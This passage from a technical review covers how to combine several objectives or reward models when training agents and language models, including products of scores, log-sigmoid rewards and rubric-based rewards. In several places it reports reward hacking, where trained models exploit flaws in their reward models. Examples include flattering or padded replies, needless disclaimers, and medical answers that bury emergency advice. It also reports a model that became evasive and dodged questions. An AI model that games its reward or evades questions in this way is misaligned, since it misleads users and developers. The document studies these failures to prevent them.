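To solve for the frequencies, the agent needs to know how its actions affect the state. In Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, based on what it has seen. It draws one environment from the distribution, finds the best policy for it and follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it draws again.

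The gap between the best possible objective and the one the agent has achieved after T steps is on average at most proportional to

L × n × D × S × √(A/T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. D measures how long it can take to get from one state to another, and L measures how steeply the objective can change. The gap therefore halves whenever the agent has four times as much experience, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of components. But L has to be finite, and the logarithm becomes infinitely steep at zero. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a plain sum of logarithms if a component can reach zero.

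Mandal and Gan get a much less encouraging bound. They measure regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy over T episodes. Their agent keeps a range of plausible environments and follows the policy that would do best in the most favourable one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret for Nash welfare is at most proportional to

n × H^(n+1) × S × √(AT).

For a policy that maximizes the lowest average, the corresponding bound is H² × S × √(AT), which doesn't depend on n. For Nash welfare, exponential growth in n is unavoidable in the worst case, since they prove that for any algorithm there is an environment in which the regret is at least proportional to n × (H/2)ⁿ × √(SAT).

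Part of this growth comes from the units, because Mandal and Gan measure regret in the raw product, without taking the n-th root. If each of the n totals can reach H, their product can reach Hⁿ. With 10 steps and five users, that is 100,000, so a shortfall of 1,000 may be only 1% of the product. Dividing the upper bound by Hⁿ leaves n × H × S × √(AT), which grows only in proportion to n. In the environment used to prove the lower bound, the best policy's product is about (H/2)ⁿ, and the loss as a share of that product also grows in proportion to n.

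The problem is more serious when users compete for the same steps. If the agent can serve only one of five users at each of 10 steps, it does best by serving each user twice, for a product of 32. A bound that allows a shortfall of 1,000 (1% of 100,000) is then useless, because an agent could leave somebody with nothing and still satisfy it.

### Training deep networks

A table is useless when there are too many states to list, as there are for a robot with cameras. Researchers then represent the policy with a neural network and use policy gradients, which means changing the network's parameters in whatever direction raises the objective. Write Jᵢ for the average total of component i under the current policy. By the chain rule, the gradient of log J₁ + … + log Jₙ is

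(1/J₁) × ∇J₁ + … + (1/Jₙ) × ∇Jₙ.

The agent therefore does ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum, except that it sets each weight to one divided by that component's current average and updates the weights as it learns.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated system with four queues, where the objective was the sum of the logarithms of the average number of packets sent from each queue. The approach did better than standard policy-gradient methods that used the combined score directly as the reward. A version of Q-learning did so badly that they left it out of their graph. Q-learning produces policies that always take the same action in the same state, but sharing a server between queues requires some randomness.

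The agent has to estimate each Jᵢ from a limited number of episodes, and the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too high on average. Suppose the true value is 1, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal averages about 1.33 instead of 1. The agent therefore gives too much weight to components it has estimated badly.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this error increases the number of samples needed. To get within ε of the best objective value, existing policy-gradient methods need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

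Their algorithm closes this gap. It usually estimates the weights from a few episodes but occasionally uses a large batch, and it scales up the difference between the large-batch and small-batch estimates enough to cancel most of the bias. They also prove that this correction is unnecessary for sufficiently smooth objectives, including the sum of logarithms, as long as every component stays above a fixed positive level. An agent that initially neglects one component completely doesn't meet that condition, although this is the case where the product's protection against neglect matters most.

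Other researchers train agents from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which avoids the expense and danger of experimenting. *FairDICE* (2025) does this for the welfare of averages. According to the replication study *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), the method adds one term to an existing algorithm to spread rewards across components, then trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the useful ones.

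In *AETDICE*, Kim and colleagues extended this to average welfare by giving the network the running total and the time as well as the state. They also made the reward at each step the increase in the transformed score. Suppose the score is the geometric mean and the running total is (4, 1). Earning 3 on the second component raises the score from 2 to 4, so the reward is 2. Earning 3 on the first component raises it only to 2.65, so the reward is 0.65. These rewards add up to the final score, so standard algorithms can maximize it.

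Kim and colleagues trained a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. When trained to maximize average welfare, the taxi served both groups in every episode. When trained to maximize the welfare of averages, it served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one case, the taxi had already served group 1 three times by the middle of an episode. The agent maximizing average welfare then switched to group 2, while the other agent continued with group 1.

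In another experiment, a simulated walking robot could move in two directions. One objective applied an exponential function to the distance walked in each direction in each episode, averaged the results for each direction across episodes, and added the logarithms of the two averages. With this objective, the robot walked in a single direction in each episode, choosing one direction 67% of the time and the other 33%. A robot trained to maximize an equally weighted sum of the distances walked diagonally.

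These experiments show that the methods work with continuous movement, but they combine very few objectives. Kim and colleagues' tests of fairness include a maze with three objectives, while a designer might want to combine dozens. Training can also be unreliable. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) reports that earlier deep-learning methods for nonlinear objectives have many settings to tune, learn slowly and often produce suboptimal policies.

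Much of this machinery is unnecessary when all the scores arrive at the end of an episode, as they do when reward models grade a language model's finished reply. The agent then has no running total to remember. The product of the scores is an ordinary single reward, and any standard algorithm can maximize its average.

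## How can several reward models be combined so that an output must be good on all of them?

One way is to turn each reward into a probability that the output is good in that respect, and then multiply the probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so an excellent score on one property can only slightly offset a terrible score on another. Raw rewards have no upper limit, so when they are added, one very high reward can outweigh a terrible one. In tests on small models, multiplying the probabilities worked better than a weighted sum of raw rewards, but it did not reliably stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward.

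### How a reward model steers a language model

Developers usually show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes asking people for comparisons instead of scores as the central move in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, says that people prefer reply y to reply z with probability

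σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two replies have the same reward, each is preferred half the time. A reply whose reward is 2.2 higher than the other's is preferred with a probability of 90%, and one whose reward is 4.6 higher with a probability of 99%. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change them, and a reward of 3 means nothing without another reward to compare it with.

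Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives reply y to some prompt, and π(y) for the same probability after training. Training maximizes

average reward − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with both averages taken over the trained model's own replies. The second average, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

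Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that training hardly changes the model if β is too large, while too small a β makes the model overfit the reward and can make its output incoherent or off topic. They cite an experiment on summaries in which quality first rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point and its reward increased.

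If the model could represent any set of probabilities, the best choice would be

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, raising a reply's reward by 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the other replies. A real network only approximates these probabilities.

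### Adding rewards already multiplies something

Suppose a developer has one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and adds their outputs. With β = 1, the factor for each reply becomes

e^(r₁ + r₂) = e^(r₁) × e^(r₂).

Adding rewards multiplies the factors they contribute to a reply's probability. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this to predict the result of training on a weighted sum of rewards without doing the training. When the weights sum to one, the ideal model gives each reply a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities from models trained on each reward separately. On mathematics problems, a combination of a model trained on correctness and one trained on answer length came close to a model trained on the weighted sum in both accuracy and length. Each of the original models matched the weighted-sum model on at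 most one of the two.

A sum of rewards doesn't protect every property in the way a product does, because this geometric mean combines the probabilities that different models give to a reply, not the reply's scores. The scores still trade off at a fixed rate. A harmlessness reward of −5 gives a factor of 0.007 and a helpfulness reward of 5 gives a factor of 148, so the two cancel exactly. With a helpfulness reward of 6, the ratio of the harmful reply's probability to its starting probability is 2.7 times the ratio for a reply that scores 0 on both.

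If one factor of a product is zero, the product is zero however large the other factors are. But a factor of e^r is zero only when the reward r is minus infinity, which no reward model gives. And because e^r has no upper limit, a large enough reward on one property can make up for any finite loss on another.

### From rewards to probabilities

Wang and colleagues avoid this by first deciding what training should achieve. They call a reply good if people would prefer it to some reference reply to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is

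p = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference reply. Subtracting it, which they call centring, also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to every reply to a prompt.

The goal is a model that replies as the starting model would if it gave only good replies. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y) × p(y). To adjust how strongly training favours good replies, Wang and colleagues raise p to the power 1/β. Training with a drift penalty multiplies π₀(y) by e^(u/β), where u is whatever reward the developer uses. The two expressions match when u = log p, so the reward should be

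u = log σ(r − r_ref).

With several properties, the goal is a reply that is good on all of them. The reward models give a separate probability for each property, but these don't determine the probability that all of them hold at once. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and reply, people's judgements about different properties are independent. Helpful replies may still be more harmful than others on average. The assumption only says that once the reply is fixed, knowing whether somebody judged it helpful gives no further information about whether they would judge it harmless. The probabilities then multiply, and the reward is

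u = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

Training on this reward maximizes the average logarithm of the product, minus the drift penalty. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so no reply scores minus infinity.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two replies. One has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties. The other has a probability of 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. A centred reward is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), that a reply is good, so adding raw rewards amounts to multiplying odds.

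| Reply | First property | Second property | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

With raw rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the probabilities of both replies by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With the transformed rewards, the ratio of the balanced reply's probability to the lopsided one's grows by a factor of about 1.8. The difference comes from the second property, because going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11 but the probability by only 1.1.

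The independence assumption matters little in this example. However the two judgements are related, the balanced reply is good on both properties with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and the lopsided one with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters much more with many properties. If ten properties each have a probability of 0.9, independence gives 0.35 for all ten together, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. It would be close to 0.9 if the ten reward models measured nearly the same thing, and the product would then penalize a single weakness ten times.

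### How much compensation remains

A reply that is as good as its reference on some property has p = 0.5. Improving the reply on that property can at most double p, which offsets at most a halving of the probability on another property. This limits trade-offs between properties more strictly than raw rewards do.

But the limit only helps when a property is near or above its reference. Far below the reference, log σ(r − r_ref) is almost exactly r − r_ref, which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Suppose one reply is 10 points below the reference on the first property and 2 points below on the second, while another is 6 points below on both. Their raw sums are equal, and the product of probabilities is only 1.13 times as high for the second reply. When a model scores far below the reference on every property, the method therefore trades one property for another at nearly the same rate as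 a plain sum.

The choice of reference therefore matters a lot, because it partly serves as a zero point. Wang and colleagues recommend a reply that is good but within the model's reach. For harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the rewards for the starting model's replies. They add the transformed rewards without weights, because lowering the reference for one property has a similar effect to giving it less weight. Replies pass the lower reference sooner, and training then concentrates on the other property.

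### Helpful and harmless at once

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the method with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. A reply counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median reply on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model they had not used in training.

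The log-sigmoid method had more successes than the weighted sum at every level of drift. Its replies also tended to have similar rewards on the two properties, whereas replies from the weighted sum often had a high reward on one and a low reward on the other. The weighted sum got worse when the model drifted far from its starting point, which suggests that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward models. A model that has drifted only a little has few opportunities to do this, so Wang and colleagues attribute the log-sigmoid method's advantage at low drift mainly to the way it combines the rewards.

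They also tried the method without any training, by generating up to 191 replies from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The log-sigmoid method performed best here too, so its advantage doesn't come only from making the training algorithm more stable.

The comparison may favor the log-sigmoid method, because a reply counted as a success only if it was good on both properties, which that method aims for and a weighted sum doesn't. Somebody who would accept slightly more harm for much more help might rank the models differently. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

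The method also helped with a single reward. If a reply's probability of being good rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw reward makes the model about 10 times as likely to produce it, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Models trained on the transformed reward relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a therapist or a lawyer. Part of the improvement with two rewards may therefore come from limiting each reward separately.

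Neither step worked alone in a test on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because subtracting the same amount from the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which model is best. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward, since zero may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

### The Inada transformation

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a different curve from economics. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, that the first crumb of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person, and that one more loaf is worth almost nothing to someone who already has a huge amount of bread. The logarithm satisfies these assumptions, which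 are part of the Inada conditions.

A logarithm can't handle the negative scores that reward models often give, so the Inada transformation uses it only above a threshold τ. With the settings that worked best, a reward r becomes

- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- 2(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

With τ = 0, a reward of 10 becomes 2.4, a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of −5 becomes −10. When two rewards are both above zero, their transformed values add up to log((r₁ + 1)(r₂ + 1)), the logarithm of a product. The transformation switches to a straight line before either factor gets close to zero.

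With that line, a large enough helpfulness reward can still make up for any harm. In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. Below the threshold, each point of harmlessness is then worth 2 points of helpfulness, compared with 1 in a plain sum. A reply with −5 for harmlessness and 11 for helpfulness scores 1, so it still beats a reply with 0 for both. If they had transformed both rewards, making up for the same harm would have taken a helpfulness reward of about 22,000, far more than a reward model is likely to give.

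They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and had a larger model compare its replies with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The model trained with the transformation had a win rate of 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness. These figures leave out ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

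To see which part of the curve mattered, they removed one part at a time:

| Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Slope of 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Straight line, slope of 1 | Slope of 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm | Slope of 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The steeper line did nearly as well without the logarithm, losing some harmlessness but gaining some helpfulness. The logarithm without the steeper line greatly reduced helpfulness, because the model kept dodging questions. Its harmlessness win rate was high, but 82% of those comparisons were ties. It is not obvious why a gentler penalty for harm would make a model more evasive, so this result may reflect how sensitive training was to the settings more than the effect of the curve. Either way, the part of the transformation that resembles a product contributed little here.

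The plain sum was also a weak baseline. When a user asked what makes up a culture besides food, the model trained on the sum praised the question, added a smiley face and gave a long disclaimer that it was not a doctor. It had apparently learned to exploit both reward models, and some of the improvement over the sum may come from reducing the reward for such tricks.

### Multiplying simple scores

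In an older experiment, Kim and Seo multiplied the scores themselves. Their paper, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), tested whether a few simple measurements could replace a learned reward model. For open-ended questions, they multiplied a reply's length by the share of its three-word sequences that were not repeats and by its relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they left out length and measured how close the reply was to a reference answer.

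They also trained a model on the sum of the same measurements. On 805 prompts, replies from the model trained on the product beat those of an older OpenAI model 37.2% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the sum. The difference is about eight replies and could easily be chance. The model trained on the product also gave shorter replies, averaging 165 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 199, and scored higher on a separate test of following instructions, 34.9 compared with 31.4.

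Kim and Seo multiplied the measurements so that a low value on one would reduce the credit for the others. For instance, a reply padded with repeated text gets less credit for its length. But length has no upper limit in their formula, so doubling it can still make up for halving the relevance. The experiment is an early sign that products can work as rewards, but it provides little evidence about combining learned reward models.

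### Tests on other models

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid method on another small model, Gemma2-2B. They used a single reward model, so the test doesn't cover combining properties, but it does check the claim that the method makes flaws in a reward harder to exploit. Disappointingly, the reward kept rising during training while an AI judge rated the replies lower and lower.

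They trained each model for one pass through the training data, then compared it with the starting model on a standard set of prompts, adjusting for reply length. A model exactly as good as the starting model would win 50% of the time.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid method prevented the collapse that the raw reward caused, but the model still ended up slightly worse than before training. Using the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm, gave the best result. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because very large ones make it hard to train the network that predicts future rewards. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas its logarithm has no lower limit.

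This creates a problem for a developer with several reward models, because adding the probabilities would again let a high one make up for a low one. Multiplying them without taking the logarithm would keep the reward between 0 and 1, and training would maximize the average probability that a reply is good on everything. But a model that starts out very bad on one property would get little reward for improving. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds at most 0.009 to the product, while it adds 2.3 to the product's logarithm.

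The logarithm causes a different problem when rewards are yes or no, as when a program checks whether an answer is correct. Most training runs in *Multi-Reward Hacking* rescale the scores within each group of replies to a prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. The log-sigmoid sum can then give the same training signal as plain addition. Suppose a failed check counts as a probability of 0.001 and a passed check as 1. With two checks, the logarithms add up to −13.8 if both fail, −6.9 if one passes and 0 if both pass. These scores are evenly spaced, as are the 0, 1 and 2 that plain addition gives, so the two sets are identical after rescaling.

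A reply that passes only the easier check therefore gets half the credit, however close to zero the developer sets the probability for a failure. Without the logarithm, the products for passing neither check, one check and both checks are 0.000001, 0.001 and 1, so passing one earns almost nothing if another reply in the group passes both. But if no reply passes both, rescaling stretches the gap between 0.000001 and 0.001, and passing only the easier check earns full credit. *Multi-Reward Hacking* describes the same effect with weighted sums. On hard prompts where no reply in the group is correct, a secondary reward earns full credit however small its weight.

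## Do products protect neglected criteria when models are trained on many rewards?

Products protect neglected criteria to some extent. In two experiments from 2026, models trained on a product of scores neglected fewer criteria than models trained on a sum of the same scores. But in the more thorough experiment, on medical advice, the product recovered only a third of what training on the sum had lost, and training on a judge's single overall score did just as well. Other experiments changed other things besides the combination rule, and in some of them a sum was no worse.

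### Rubrics as rewards

Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether a reply is good but a judge model can go through a checklist. In the standard version, the reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (total of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights.

The weights may not have the effect the developer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that if the judge gives graded scores, equally weighted criteria can add unequal amounts to the reward. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for meeting either of two criteria, but gives 0.7 for failing the first and 0.1 for failing the second. The judge always scores success above failure, but meeting the second criterion adds four times as much to a sum as meeting the first. A product has the same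 problem, since meeting the second criterion multiplies the reward by 9 and meeting the first by only about 1.3. Pass-or-fail verdicts remove the imbalance, but then many replies get the same reward.

Some researchers multiply only the criteria that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts with a weighted sum and multiplies it by zero if the reply fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. Optional criteria can then raise a reply's score only if the reply is acceptable. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead maps which criteria depend on others and adjusts each criterion's credit accordingly.

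### Grading replies against each other

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply gets an advantage:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO is a variant of an older method, PPO, and removes the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

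A variant called GDPO computes an advantage for each reward separately and then adds or averages them. *GDPO* argues that this distinguishes replies that would get the same advantage if the rewards were combined first. According to *SAW* (2026), GDPO standardizes the combined advantages a second time. GDPO did better than GRPO at tool use, mathematics and coding.

The table compares three ways of scoring a group of four replies, each with an accuracy score and a brevity score. The GDPO column shows the average of the separate advantages, before any second standardization.

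| Scores | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | GRPO on the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.24 | −0.23 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.24 | 1.61 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.58 | 0.24 | −0.23 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | −1.73 | −0.72 | −1.15 |

Training on the sum or with GDPO makes the two lopsided replies more likely. Training on the geometric mean makes them slightly less likely, because it gives them rewards below the group's average.

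Two other variants, GMPO and GSPO, also use a geometric mean, but they apply it to token ratios instead of rewards. A token's ratio is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the reply. GRPO takes the ordinary average of these ratios, while GMPO and GSPO take the geometric mean, as *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) describes. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 101, the ordinary average is 2 and the geometric mean is 1.05. *SignalReasoner* (2026) gives this resistance to outliers as the reason for using GMPO. The geometric mean makes training more stable, but it doesn't affect how accuracy trades off against brevity, because the reward has already combined the two.

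### Medical advice trained on a sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most detailed comparison. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with long checklists. Each training run had 300 steps, with eight replies per prompt, and the main results are averages over three runs.

The study measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. These test whether the reply makes the right decision for the particular user, for example whether it states clearly that somebody needs emergency care.

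Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The replies became about four times as long. The model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another reply, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

An AI judge produced both scores. On a set of replies that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average physician's 0.65. Two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical replies, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

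Length doesn't explain the low appropriateness, since a model trained to write replies 42% shorter scored 27.1, hardly better. The training questions don't explain it either. A model that learned by imitating good replies from the same dataset, without any reward, scored 66.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness, but only because the model then learned very little.

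Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed duplicate and formatting criteria from the score, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3. This is some evidence that developers can't fix a sum by choosing better weights, though the researchers tested only one set.

### The same criteria, multiplied

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the checklist into two to five groups, called dimensions. In deciding how urgently a patient needs care, for example, the dimensions are ruling out dangerous conditions, investigating further and deciding what the patient should do next. Let qᵢ be 1 if a reply meets criterion i, or avoids the mistake that criterion i describes, and 0 otherwise. The score of a dimension is the product of the qᵢ for its criteria, so it is 1 only if all of them hold. The reward is

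(W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K),

where S_k is the score of dimension k and W_k is the total weight of its criteria, ignoring minus signs. The dimensions are still added together, so a reply can make up for failing one dimension by passing another.

Multiplying changes which criteria are worth working on. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model meets criterion i, and suppose the criteria hold independently of one another. A small increase in pᵢ then raises the expected reward at the rate

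(the dimension's share of the total weight) × (the product of pⱼ over the dimension's other criteria).

Suppose a dimension has 40% of the weight and four equally weighted criteria. The model makes the right decision about urgent care with probability 0.1 and meets each of the three easy criteria with probability 0.9. In a weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities increases the reward at the same rate, 0.1. In a product, the rate is 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 for the urgent-care decision and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.03 for each easy criterion. The rate for the urgent-care decision is nine times as high because its probability is one-ninth that of each easy criterion.

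The drawback of a product is that a model that fails every criterion learns slowly. If all four probabilities were 0.1, the rate would be 0.0004 for each criterion, compared with 0.1 for the sum.

To check these incentives before training, the researchers edited the model's replies to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording a reply without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little.

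| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for empty mentions. But deleting the key advice lowered the reward no more with grouping than with the sum, even though a product should penalize this sacrifice most. A likely reason is that many of the affected dimensions had already failed for other reasons, and a product that is already zero can't fall further.

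Unlike plain grouping, ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole dimension fail, such as delaying urgent care. The next table separates the effects of these changes.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
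| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The third row is the fairest test of multiplication because the criteria, their wording, the training questions and the training algorithm all stayed the same. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost. However, grouping also changes how the judge works. It gives one verdict per group of criteria, and might be stricter or more lenient than when it checks them one by one.

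The other rows make it hard to credit the product in particular. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave a score from 1 to 10 did about as well as ProRubric, and so did a version with partial credit for each dimension. The researchers don't claim that requiring every criterion to hold is the best rule. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

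ProRubric still ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, though its score fell more slowly than the sum's. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness was 50.3 with ProRubric and 35.9 with the sum after 50 steps, and 35.3 and 23.8 at the end. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the addition across dimensions, which still rewards a model for writing more. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single dimension involves no such addition and also lost 17 points. It lost them even though, in about two thirds of its groups of replies, every reply got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

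The results also depend on the subject. Training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so most of ProRubric's improvement there came from something other than the combination rule. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a research question, the sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1, but ProRubric was ahead by 1.3 points on average over seven benchmarks.

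### Redesigning molecules

Gao and colleagues compared a product with a sum on a task in which a language model modifies a molecule to improve its deficient properties, such as how well it enters the brain or how toxic it is to the liver. An attempt succeeds only if every deficient property improves by a set margin and every other property stays within a margin of its original value.

They started from a Mistral 7B model already trained on examples of the task, then trained it with GRPO and with GDPO. The starting model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules.

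| Reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or smooth minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with rescaled property scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the average made the model worse than before. The model also changed the molecules much more than it should have. Their similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.35, but stayed at 0.58 when the model was trained on the geometric mean.

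The rescaling in the last row uses a sigmoid function that scores a property 0.5 when it is exactly on target. With a typical setting, a property scores about 0.007 if it misses its target by a full margin and about 0.993 if it beats it by a full margin. Suppose one molecule beats two targets by a full margin and misses a third by the same amount, while another is exactly on all three targets. Only the second molecule succeeds, but the first has the higher average, 0.66 compared with 0.5. The second has the higher geometric mean, 0.5 compared with 0.19.

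The increase from 24.2% to 39.7% comes from changing only the combination rule, but both models were trained on scores that had not been rescaled. A property with a wide numerical range can dominate an average of such scores, whereas the geometric mean is scale invariant. Gao and colleagues didn't report a model trained on the average of the rescaled scores, so some of the product's advantage may come from handling different scales. The GDPO results suggest that scale doesn't explain all of the advantage, because GDPO removes the differences in scale by standardizing each property before averaging, and its average did even worse.

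Gao and colleagues blame the average's failure on the shape of the frontier, but not every frontier drives an average to a corner.

### Scores below zero

Gao and colleagues couldn't use a geometric mean with GDPO because of negative numbers. GDPO standardizes each property within the group of candidates, which makes the average score zero and many of the scores negative. They therefore used a smooth minimum,

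−log(e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) + … + e^(−zₙ)),

where zᵢ is the standardized score for property i. Suppose one candidate has scores of 1.5 and −1.0, and another has 0.2 and 0.2. The first has the higher average, 0.25 compared with 0.2, but the second has the higher smooth minimum, −0.49 compared with −1.08.

The smooth minimum gives most of the weight to the lowest score. For the first candidate, a small improvement to the lower score raises the smooth minimum about 12 times as much as the same improvement to the higher one. But unlike a geometric mean, the smooth minimum can never rise by more than the score being improved.

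Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) show in *RVPO* that a rule can maximize a geometric mean and still let a high score make up for a low one. The exponential e^z is always positive, and the logarithm of the geometric mean of e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) is the average of the z's. Plain GDPO, which maximizes that average, therefore also maximizes a geometric mean. A version of the smooth minimum corresponds to a power mean of the same exponentials with p below zero. The geometric mean is the case p = 0, so on this scale protection starts only below it.

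Their experiments compare this smooth minimum with GDPO's average, using the same standardized rewards for both. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on medical rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria and tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The table gives each model's best and final scores, averaged over five training runs.

| Model size | GDPO, best / final | Weighted sum with GRPO, best / final | Smooth minimum, best / final |
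|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
| 7B | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14B | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.232 / 0.039 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

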